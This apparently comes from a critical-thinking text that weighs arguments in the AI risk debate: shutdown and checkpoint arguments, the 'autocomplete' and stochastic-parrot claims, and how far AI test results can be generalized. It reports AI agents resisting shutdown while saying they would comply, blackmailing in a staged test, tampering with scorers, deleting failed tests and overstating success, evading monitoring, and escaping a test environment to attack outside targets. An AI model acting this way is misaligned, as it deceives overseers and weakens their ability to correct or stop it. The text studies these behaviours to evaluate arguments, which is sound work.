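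Uncertainty about who is asking seems to explain much of the disobedience, and some caution is desirable, since anyone could sabotage an agent that stops whenever a file tells it to. But uncertainty does not explain all of the disobedience. In the tests based on real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those cases made up less than 1% of all the tests in that set. For some models, the stated reason was to finish the task. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

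Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates with a different kind of test. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. The researchers counted anything the agent did to prevent, delay or reverse such a change, even a mild protest before complying. Across 15 models, agents did this in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those episodes, the human did not get the outcome they needed.

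In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when it could check the request. Biyani and colleagues ordered the model to stop, while Zhang and colleagues left the decision to the agent, often when permanent deletion was at stake and nobody was reviewing its actions. Quoting only the 1% or only the 64% as the rate at which the model resists shutdown is a hasty generalization.

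The second study also gives evidence about why agents resist. In the scenarios where the researchers varied the stakes, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion and 12% when they faced a restriction, which suggests that the agent's own fate sometimes matters. In another scenario, a coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of episodes. That share rose to 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes, which is a reason to hesitate that has nothing to do with survival.

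The Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an incident that happened outside testing, involving a model working as a research assistant inside OpenAI. The model read that a system update would shut it down and considered arranging its own restart. It dropped the idea and instead left handover notes and alerted the researchers. An OpenAI safety researcher said this was not misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

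Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) warns that real AI may be harder to shut down than HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The tests don't show this, and people who cite them as evidence for it are equivocating on "resist". The word can mean disobeying a request or obstructing a shutdown procedure inside a test, or it can mean preventing people from cutting the model's power. Some models did more than disobey. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered directly with the procedure in 46% of the episodes that Zhang and colleagues counted against it. But none of the tests measured whether a model could stop people from switching off the computers it ran on.

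The results do weaken the premise that people would notice the danger in time. When agents in Zhang and colleagues' study showed self-preservation, their words matched their actions in only 43% of cases. In another 35%, they promised to take the necessary step but never did, so an operator who read only the conversation might have thought nothing was wrong.

### Stopping earlier

The unplug argument becomes much stronger if people don't have to wait for an emergency. Swoboda and colleagues call this version the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. Condensed, it runs:

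1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it became a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent an existential catastrophe from superintelligence.

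Steven Pinker advises against building a tamperproof doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would want to preserve us, as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

In this version of the argument, people need to stop the danger only once. If they had an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each of five checkpoints, the danger would get past all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). But the chances are not independent, because one mistake can defeat several checkpoints. If there is a 20% chance that nobody will recognize the danger until it is too late, the risk is at least 20%, however many checkpoints there are.

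The conclusion also makes it easy to equivocate on "can" by treating what people are able to do as what they will do. A smoker can quit on any day, but he may still die of smoking because he never does. Premise 3 shows that people will have opportunities to prevent a catastrophe, but someone who calls the risk negligible also has to show that people will use those opportunities.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after the creation of a superintelligence offer little protection. By definition, it would greatly outperform people in nearly every domain, so they expect it to get resources without our help, anticipate a shutdown and prepare for it. They also think essential services might come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Even if it depended on people, as Richards and colleagues argue, it could keep them alive without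 leaving them in control, as a farmer does with his cows.

This objection can also beg the question, if it assumes that great intelligence guarantees victory from every position. Even a superintelligence could not beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. A system with no outside connections and little time would have fewer ways to prepare than one that already ran half the economy. The objection shows that we can't count on the late checkpoints, but not that they would certainly fail.

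Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping a superintelligence before it is built. That would work only if people could tell they were about to build something dangerous and cooperated to stop everyone from building it. New abilities can surprise developers, who understand little about how their systems work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

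That refusal is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies that saw no danger in 2023 might act differently if they did see it, just as office workers who ignore a fire drill may still leave when they smell smoke. But we don't know whether a dangerous AI would show clear signs of danger before it was too late.

Swoboda and colleagues also observe that people who warn about AI agree that human choices at checkpoints matter. They note that the call for a pause was itself an attempt to use one. The Checkpoints argument therefore gives both sides a reason to prepare for intervention.

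### Verdicts

For today's systems, a weaker form of the unplug argument is sound. A company can normally switch off a model that runs on its own computers, whether or not the model cooperates, but this doesn't prevent damage that happens quickly or stop copies that other people run. A weaker form of Russell's reply is also sound, since an unfinished task can lead a model to disregard a request to stop, though clear and verifiable instructions usually prevent this. The argument that today's AI can't be shut down because models resist in tests is unsound even in a weaker form, but the same tests are a good reason not to make shutdown depend on a model's cooperation.

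The unplug argument cannot be repaired as a reason to dismiss the risk from a hypothetical superintelligence, because it assumes the control that is in dispute. Russell's reply is sound if it claims only that such a system might have a reason to resist being unplugged, whatever its goal. The argument from the off-switch game is sound as stated for machines that want what people want and are unsure what that is, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be such a machine. The Checkpoints argument is sound if weakened to the claim that people have opportunities to prevent a catastrophe, the most reliable of which come before anyone builds a superintelligence.

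## Is current AI only autocomplete?

Some people think nobody will ever need an emergency off switch for AI, because the language models behind today's chatbots are only a bigger version of the software that suggests the next word on a phone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids", which the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote in *Going Whole Hog*, their defence of the view that chatbots have minds. If Marcus's description is complete, there is no more reason to fear a chatbot than a phone keyboard.

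### How a language model learns

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for instance, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a series of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The model starts with random settings, so its first predictions are no better than chance. In training, it receives a piece of real text, such as "The cat is on the", and an algorithm compares its prediction with the token that actually followed. The usual measure of error is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the right token. If that token was "mat", the error is about 4.6 when the model gave it a probability of 1%, and about 0.7 when the model gave it 50%. The algorithm adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this billions of times. To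 write, the finished model chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Developers then train it further. In one common method, people rank several responses to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the first model until its responses score well.

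*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes a more recent training method that replaces human judgement with a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code works. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps, find some of their own mistakes and try another approach before they answer.

"Autocomplete" fairly describes pretraining and how a model produces text one token at a time, but it leaves out what later training rewards. A model that has learned to choose tokens that lead to a correct proof is no longer predicting what someone on the internet would have written next.

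### What "only" assumes

In standard form, the autocomplete argument is:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. (Unstated) Nothing that only predicts the next token can understand or plan.
3. (Unstated) Nothing that cannot understand or plan can be dangerous.
4. Therefore, language models are not dangerous.

Premise 1 is roughly true if "only" means that the model produces all its output by predicting tokens, but for premise 2 to be plausible, "only" must mean that the model has no other abilities. Predicting tokens can require other abilities. For example, the most reliable way to predict what follows "4,817 + 2,965 =" is to add the numbers.

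Cappelen and Dever call the step from "it is X" to "it is just X" the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

Millière and Buckner (2024) had already named a similar mistake in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They call it the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that a system can't have some ability because we can describe its workings in simpler terms. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. In their 2026 article, Millière and Buckner identify two errors in the version of this argument about language models. It ignores the training that comes after pretraining, and it mistakes the task a system was trained on for a full description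 of what the system does.

Describing a model as a next-token predictor also explains very little. Grzankowski (2024) points out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that users would not be satisfied with just any next token. A model predicts tokens whether its answer is right or wrong, so we need to know something else about it to explain the difference.

The redescription fallacy is related to the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. No brick in a house has room for a family, but the house does. People reason this way about AI when they say that choosing one word takes no planning, so choosing 10,000 words takes none either. In the redescription fallacy, the speaker instead describes the whole system in simpler terms, such as "it multiplies numbers", and treats that description as complete.

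We can test this reasoning by applying it to the brain, which we know can understand English. The brain is only neurons firing, and no neuron understands English, so by the same reasoning no brain understands English. That conclusion is false, so this pattern of argument is unreliable.

The linguist Emily Bender objects to such comparisons. Her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) quotes a complaint that treating brains and computers as alike gives the mind "less complexity than is owed, and the computer more wisdom than is due". But the test doesn't assume that brains work like language models, and the piano example makes the same point without mentioning people. The test shows only that a sceptic needs a better reason for premise 2, not that language models understand anything.

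### Stochastic parrots

The best-known reason comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings.
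2. A language model learns only from forms.
3. (Unstated) Nothing can learn meanings from forms alone.
4. Therefore, a language model does not understand language.

Bender and Alexander Koller had supported premise 3 in 2020 with a story about a clever octopus. It taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. It does well until the other person asks for help fighting off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say.

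Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model's text seems meaningful because people automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions behind any text they read. Bender develops this point in a 2026 lecture. Suppose someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks a friend if it is raining. If the friend says yes and the person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, the friend can still reply, "I didn't say that." What the friend meant depends on what the two people know and intend, not on the words alone. According to Bender, a chatbot has no intentions of this kind.

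Other sceptics focus on reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that models only appear to infer the best explanation of the facts, because they generate text from probabilities learned from human writing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they can plan. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, so it can learn to continue a good plan without learning to make one. This is a real weakness of pretraining, but it doesn't apply in the same way when developers reward a model for solving whole problems by itself.

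Whether the parrot argument succeeds depends on what grasping meaning requires. If it requires taking part in a shared activity with other people, Bender may well be right that language models don't do it. But a system that doesn't grasp meaning in this sense could still be very good at chemistry or computer hacking. If grasping meaning requires only an accurate internal picture of what the words are about, experiments can test whether a model has one.

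Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody showed it a board or told it the rules, but the researchers found a map of the board in its internal activity. When they changed a square on this map, the model's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Later work complicated the result by suggesting that the model relies on a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. There is also no evidence that it uses the map to plan several moves ahead.

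*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models by describing invented languages with rare or unknown combinations of features and asking the models to use them. Familiar patterns from the training data often pointed to the wrong answer, but the models' answers tended to move in the direction the descriptions required. Some complex translations matched the answer key exactly, though results varied between models. This is good evidence against the claim that models can only recombine familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that they intend to communicate.

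Premise 2 is also less accurate than it was in 2021. When people rate answers for factual accuracy, their ratings contain information about the world as well as about word order. In an earlier lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Read charitably, she may have meant that nothing in training favors true statements over false ones. That is close to right for pretraining, since a common falsehood can be the most likely next phrase, but wrong for training that rewards only correct answers.

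The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* concludes that the parrot claim is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. This makes the claim easy to use as a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker defends the modest claim that chatbots have no communicative intent, then argues as if this showed that chatbots can't do anything difficult.

Defenders of language models make mistakes too. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the parrot label an insult to people's intelligence and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts". The number of users shows that people find the text useful, but it doesn't show whether the model understands it.

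### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite extreme, that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They start from the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, that whatever knows things has beliefs, and that whatever answers questions performs actions, which require intentions and goals.

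A sceptic can say that the octopus also seemed to understand. Cappelen and Dever reply that they are offering evidence of understanding, not a definition of it. We suspect Jones of murder if we find him standing over a corpse with a knife, even though he could be innocent. In their view, imaginary cases like the octopus show only the familiar point that evidence can mislead.

But the knife is strong evidence because innocent people rarely stand over corpses holding one. Developers train chatbots to give the answers that a person who understood the question would give, so a chatbot might give them whether or not it understood. Bender argues that we can't trust our impression of understanding when we read fluent text, so an argument that starts from that impression won't persuade anyone who shares Bender's doubts.

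Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they warn against treating a system's mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they think. An alien with perfect recall would be wrong to decide that humans are mindless because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail on variations of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Such failures show that a model's abilities are unreliable, but they don't show that it has none.

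### What these systems could do by late 2026

In August 2026, Howlett reported in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but could not prove the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude's help. Aaronson (2026) announced it on his blog under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to explain to angry readers that he was being ironic.

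The proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but doubted that it would carry over to other fields. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Claude relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was also impressive but led to little outside chess.

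These are reasonable doubts about how general the achievement is, but premise 2 still fails because a token predictor played a large part in work that mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 160 years. A sceptic could correctly object that a model with a proof checker and a mathematician is more than a token predictor, but a dangerous AI system would probably have tools and human helpers too.

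The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should give people insight they can share, and that millions of lines of code do not. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but their objection is about what people understand, so it doesn't show a limit on what machines can do.

Evidence about planning comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. The length of task that a model can complete is its time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*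 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these results with tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A model can't finish a long task without keeping track of what it has done and what remains, whatever we call that ability.

In the same round of tests, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

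Language models may nevertheless be speeding up work on their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

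### Danger without understanding

Premise 3 fails even if language models are only "stochastic parrots", because something can do harm without understanding anything. A virus can kill millions of people without understanding or planning. A language model can do harm when software carries out the commands it writes. One of those commands could delete a hospital's records even if the model doesn't understand what a hospital is.

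People who cite the parrot paper to show that language models are harmless reverse its argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that these systems were dangerous partly because they didn't understand what they wrote. They expected models to repeat stereotypes and abuse from their training data, and readers to trust fluent text that no one had vouched for. They also worried about deliberate misuse, and cited research on how GPT-3 could produce text for extremists. These harms fall far short of human extinction, but they show that a system can be dangerous without understanding anything. Kempt and Lavie add that the parrot image may now increase the danger, because it leads people to underestimate the systems they use and weakens demand for regulation.

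Taking control from humanity would require something like planning. As with the two senses of "intelligence" that Müller and Cannon distinguish, what matters here is whether a system can achieve results in many environments, not whether it has an inner life. A better version of the autocomplete argument would therefore be about results:

1. Language models have improved fastest at tasks where a program can check the answer.
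2. They are much less reliable at tasks that call for judgement and have no quick check.
3. Taking control from humanity would require a great deal of such judgement.
4. Therefore, today's models are less dangerous than their record in mathematics and programming suggests.

This argument is plausible, and METR's results support premise 2. But some dangerous tasks can be checked quickly, such as breaking into a computer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The conclusion also applies only to today's models. AI has overcome limits that sceptics named in the past, and premise 2 could also stop being true.

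### Reading minds into text

The opposite mistake is to take fluent text as a window onto a mind. In 2022, as *Behaviourism's Revenge* recounts, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that a language model he had been talking to showed signs of consciousness, and tried to find it a lawyer. People who fear AI can make the same mistake when they share a conversation in which a chatbot begs not to be switched off. In standard form:

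1. The model wrote that it was afraid of being switched off.
2. (Unstated) Whatever writes that it is afraid is afraid.
3. Therefore, the model is afraid of being switched off and will try to prevent it.

Premise 2 is a fairly good rule for letters from friends, but for a language model it leaves out an obvious alternative. The model may have produced what usually comes next in such a conversation, which it learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about frightened robots. The user may also have steered it toward that response.

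The same fault appears in reassuring conclusions. A chatbot that writes kindly may not have kind aims, and one that denies having feelings may do so because its developers trained it to. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Bender that people judge chatbots using assumptions they carry over from humans, and with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories of mind contain similar assumptions.

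Looking inside a model doesn't yet settle whether it is only autocomplete. Millière and Buckner describe work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested tools meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Tools trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to recognize something that often accompanies truth, such as sounding like a simple sentence from Wikipedia.

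The repair is to replace the claim about feelings with one about behaviour:

1. In many varied tests, the model acts to keep itself running, even when it has clear instructions to stop and no unfinished task.
2. Behaviour that appears across many varied tests will probably also appear in similar situations elsewhere.
3. Therefore, the model will probably act to keep itself running in similar situations elsewhere.

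The repaired argument needs evidence of what a model does, which can differ from what it writes, as Zhang and colleagues found in their shutdown tests. It leaves open whether the model feels anything, and developers don't need to answer that question before they protect the off switch.

### Verdicts

No version of the autocomplete argument gives good reason to think that language models can't be dangerous. A version with a weaker conclusion is sound, namely that success on checkable tasks may make today's models look more dangerous than they are. Millière and Buckner's charge of a redescription fallacy is sound as stated, since they claim only that a simple description of a system does not rule out sophisticated abilities.

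The stochastic parrot argument is sound if it is limited to the point that fluent text doesn't prove that a model understands or means anything, which sets no limit on what a model can achieve. Cappelen and Dever's argument is also sound only in a weaker form, that reliable answers are some evidence of something like knowledge but don't establish a complete mind. The inference from frightened or friendly text to a model's real desires is sound only if it is changed to an inference from how the model consistently behaves to how it is likely to behave.

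## When do examples, trends and analogies support a general claim about AI?

People on both sides of the AI debate often generalize from limited evidence, such as one alarming experiment, a clean safety record, a few years of progress or a comparison with an earlier technology. Reasoning from known cases to unknown ones is the only way to learn about the future, but it becomes a hasty generalization when the known cases are too few or too unlike the ones the conclusion is about.

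### Chimpanzees and staged tests

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, a young chimpanzee. Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought they were about to show that apes could master language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim seemed to make signs almost at random until someone gave him what he wanted, and in one sequence of 16 signs he repeatedly demanded an orange.

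In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming was repeating these mistakes. They use "scheming" broadly, for any covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want. The team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and took the danger seriously. They objected that the research relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no agreed account of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human beliefs and desires.

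In one anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another experiment, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal.

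An alarming story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. In shutdown tests, a model gets conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. The model might switch between the two, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

People who generalize from such experiments argue roughly as follows:

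1. In a staged test, a model blackmailed someone to reach its goal.
2. (Unstated) Models often do in ordinary use what they do in staged tests.
3. Therefore, models will often blackmail people in ordinary use.

Premise 2 is the hasty generalization. Researchers choose scenarios that are likely to produce bad behaviour, so using their results to estimate how common that behaviour is would be like using crash tests to estimate the number of road accidents.

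The experiment still refutes the claim that a model would never blackmail a person, because one case is enough to disprove it. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who presented a single example of a model hiding insider trading from its manager as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. Other people make a mistake when they cite such a study as if it had measured a tendency.

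Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. They illustrate the problem with anecdotes using a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. We can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, so we have to see whether it happens again. They are right about what to believe, but high stakes can still change what it is sensible to do. People don't conclude there is a fire every time a smoke alarm goes off, but they still install sensitive alarms because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

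The paper concedes that its comparison fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not becoming more capable every few months. AI researchers who run every possible control might publish only after the model they studied is obsolete.

Some of the evidence has improved since 2025. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked models only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the intended target relies on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This comparison partly answers the complaint about controls, because the scenario alone can't explain why one model attacks more than another. In earlier real incidents, AI systems had also attacked targets outside the exercise they were meant to complete.

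The new test doesn't give a rate for ordinary use either, because a language model simulated the whole environment and the testers turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. They wanted to know what the model would attempt when nothing stopped it, which is also worth knowing.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

Several reports in 2026 gave the impression that AI agents in general misbehave. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes unauthorized online actions during a British evaluation, under a headline about "AI agents" going rogue again. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

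A model counts as having cheated whether it cheats once in a thousand attempts or every time, so "all five" doesn't show how often the models cheat, even though it sounds like a high rate. Sentences like "AI agents cheat" are hard to refute because people accept them even when there are many exceptions, just as they accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" though most mosquitoes don't carry it.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using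 and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a user learns little from the claim that "AI agents cheat". Even among Google's agents, rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Someone who tested only GPT-6.2 Astra might conclude that cheating was nearly solved, while someone who tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash might conclude that agents usually cheat.

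The averages hide differences between tasks too. A model with a 4% cheating rate might cheat in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the model would be safe for most work but useless for one kind. The figures are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

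Evidence from ordinary use helps show whether tests exaggerate a problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of the sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ for other users, but they are shares of a known number of sessions.

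A count of AI failures is much less useful without the number of uses it came from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, which it warns are unverified. It rates 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, but that is a share of the reported incidents, not of all agent sessions. If the reports came from 36,000 sessions, about one session in ten went wrong. If they came from 360 million, it was about one in 100,000. The list is still useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong.

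Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a further inference, that a model that cheats on small tasks will behave worse when more is at stake. Higher stakes might make a model more careful, as they do many people, or give it more reason to cheat. Faisal mentions some evidence for the second possibility, Anthropic's finding in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

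This incident shows that cheating on a test can cause harm outside the test. But it doesn't show that a model with a low cheating rate would be safe in charge of a power station, or that one with a high rate would try to seize power. To support either conclusion, we would need tests with higher stakes.

### What a clean record shows

People who dismiss the risk often generalize in the other direction, from good behaviour so far:

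1. A model has passed every safety test.
2. (Unstated) A model that has passed every test will not fail in use.
3. Therefore, the model is safe to use.

How much support premise 1 gives depends on the number of tests. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A common upper limit on the failure rate *p* is the rate at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. For small rates, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*) and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

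Trials without a failure are still informative. A model that failed 2% of the time would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but one that cheated at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would have about a 9% chance.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet in use. Three hundred slight rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300 independent ones. More tests of the same kind won't expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

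The argument that AI has been around for years and hasn't killed us is weaker still. A ten-year-old has never caused a car crash, but that isn't evidence that she drives well. A record without catastrophes is reassuring only to the extent that past systems could have caused one. We can infer very little from it about a system with far greater abilities and far more control over money, weapons or infrastructure.

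### Pinker and Alexander on whether AI will keep improving

Whether such a system will exist depends partly on whether recent progress will continue. In autumn 2026, Steven Pinker debated this with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. That September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) maintained that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous. He argued that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people and on to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and it is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

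In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October that nothing so grand was needed. Alexander argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will be more intelligent than people.

Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. He says Pinker was already sceptical of further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. By 2022, Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that later models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

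In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI at the time couldn't tell that someone who was alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". This prediction was more modest than Alexander's summary suggests, because AI could improve without improving exponentially. But it has held up badly too, at least judging by METR's time horizons, which have grown exponentially.

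According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, in 2022 Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Blunders are a poor basis for predicting a technology's future, because they show what it can't do yet. Impressive successes can also mislead if people forget how many attempts failed.

In standard form, Alexander's argument is:

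1. Each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last.
2. (Unstated) Later generations will improve by enough to overtake people.
3. Therefore, some later generation will be more intelligent than people.

Premise 2 requires more than continued improvement. A walker who covers half the remaining distance to a wall every minute keeps getting closer but never reaches it. So Alexander also needs some reason to think AI will not level off below human ability.

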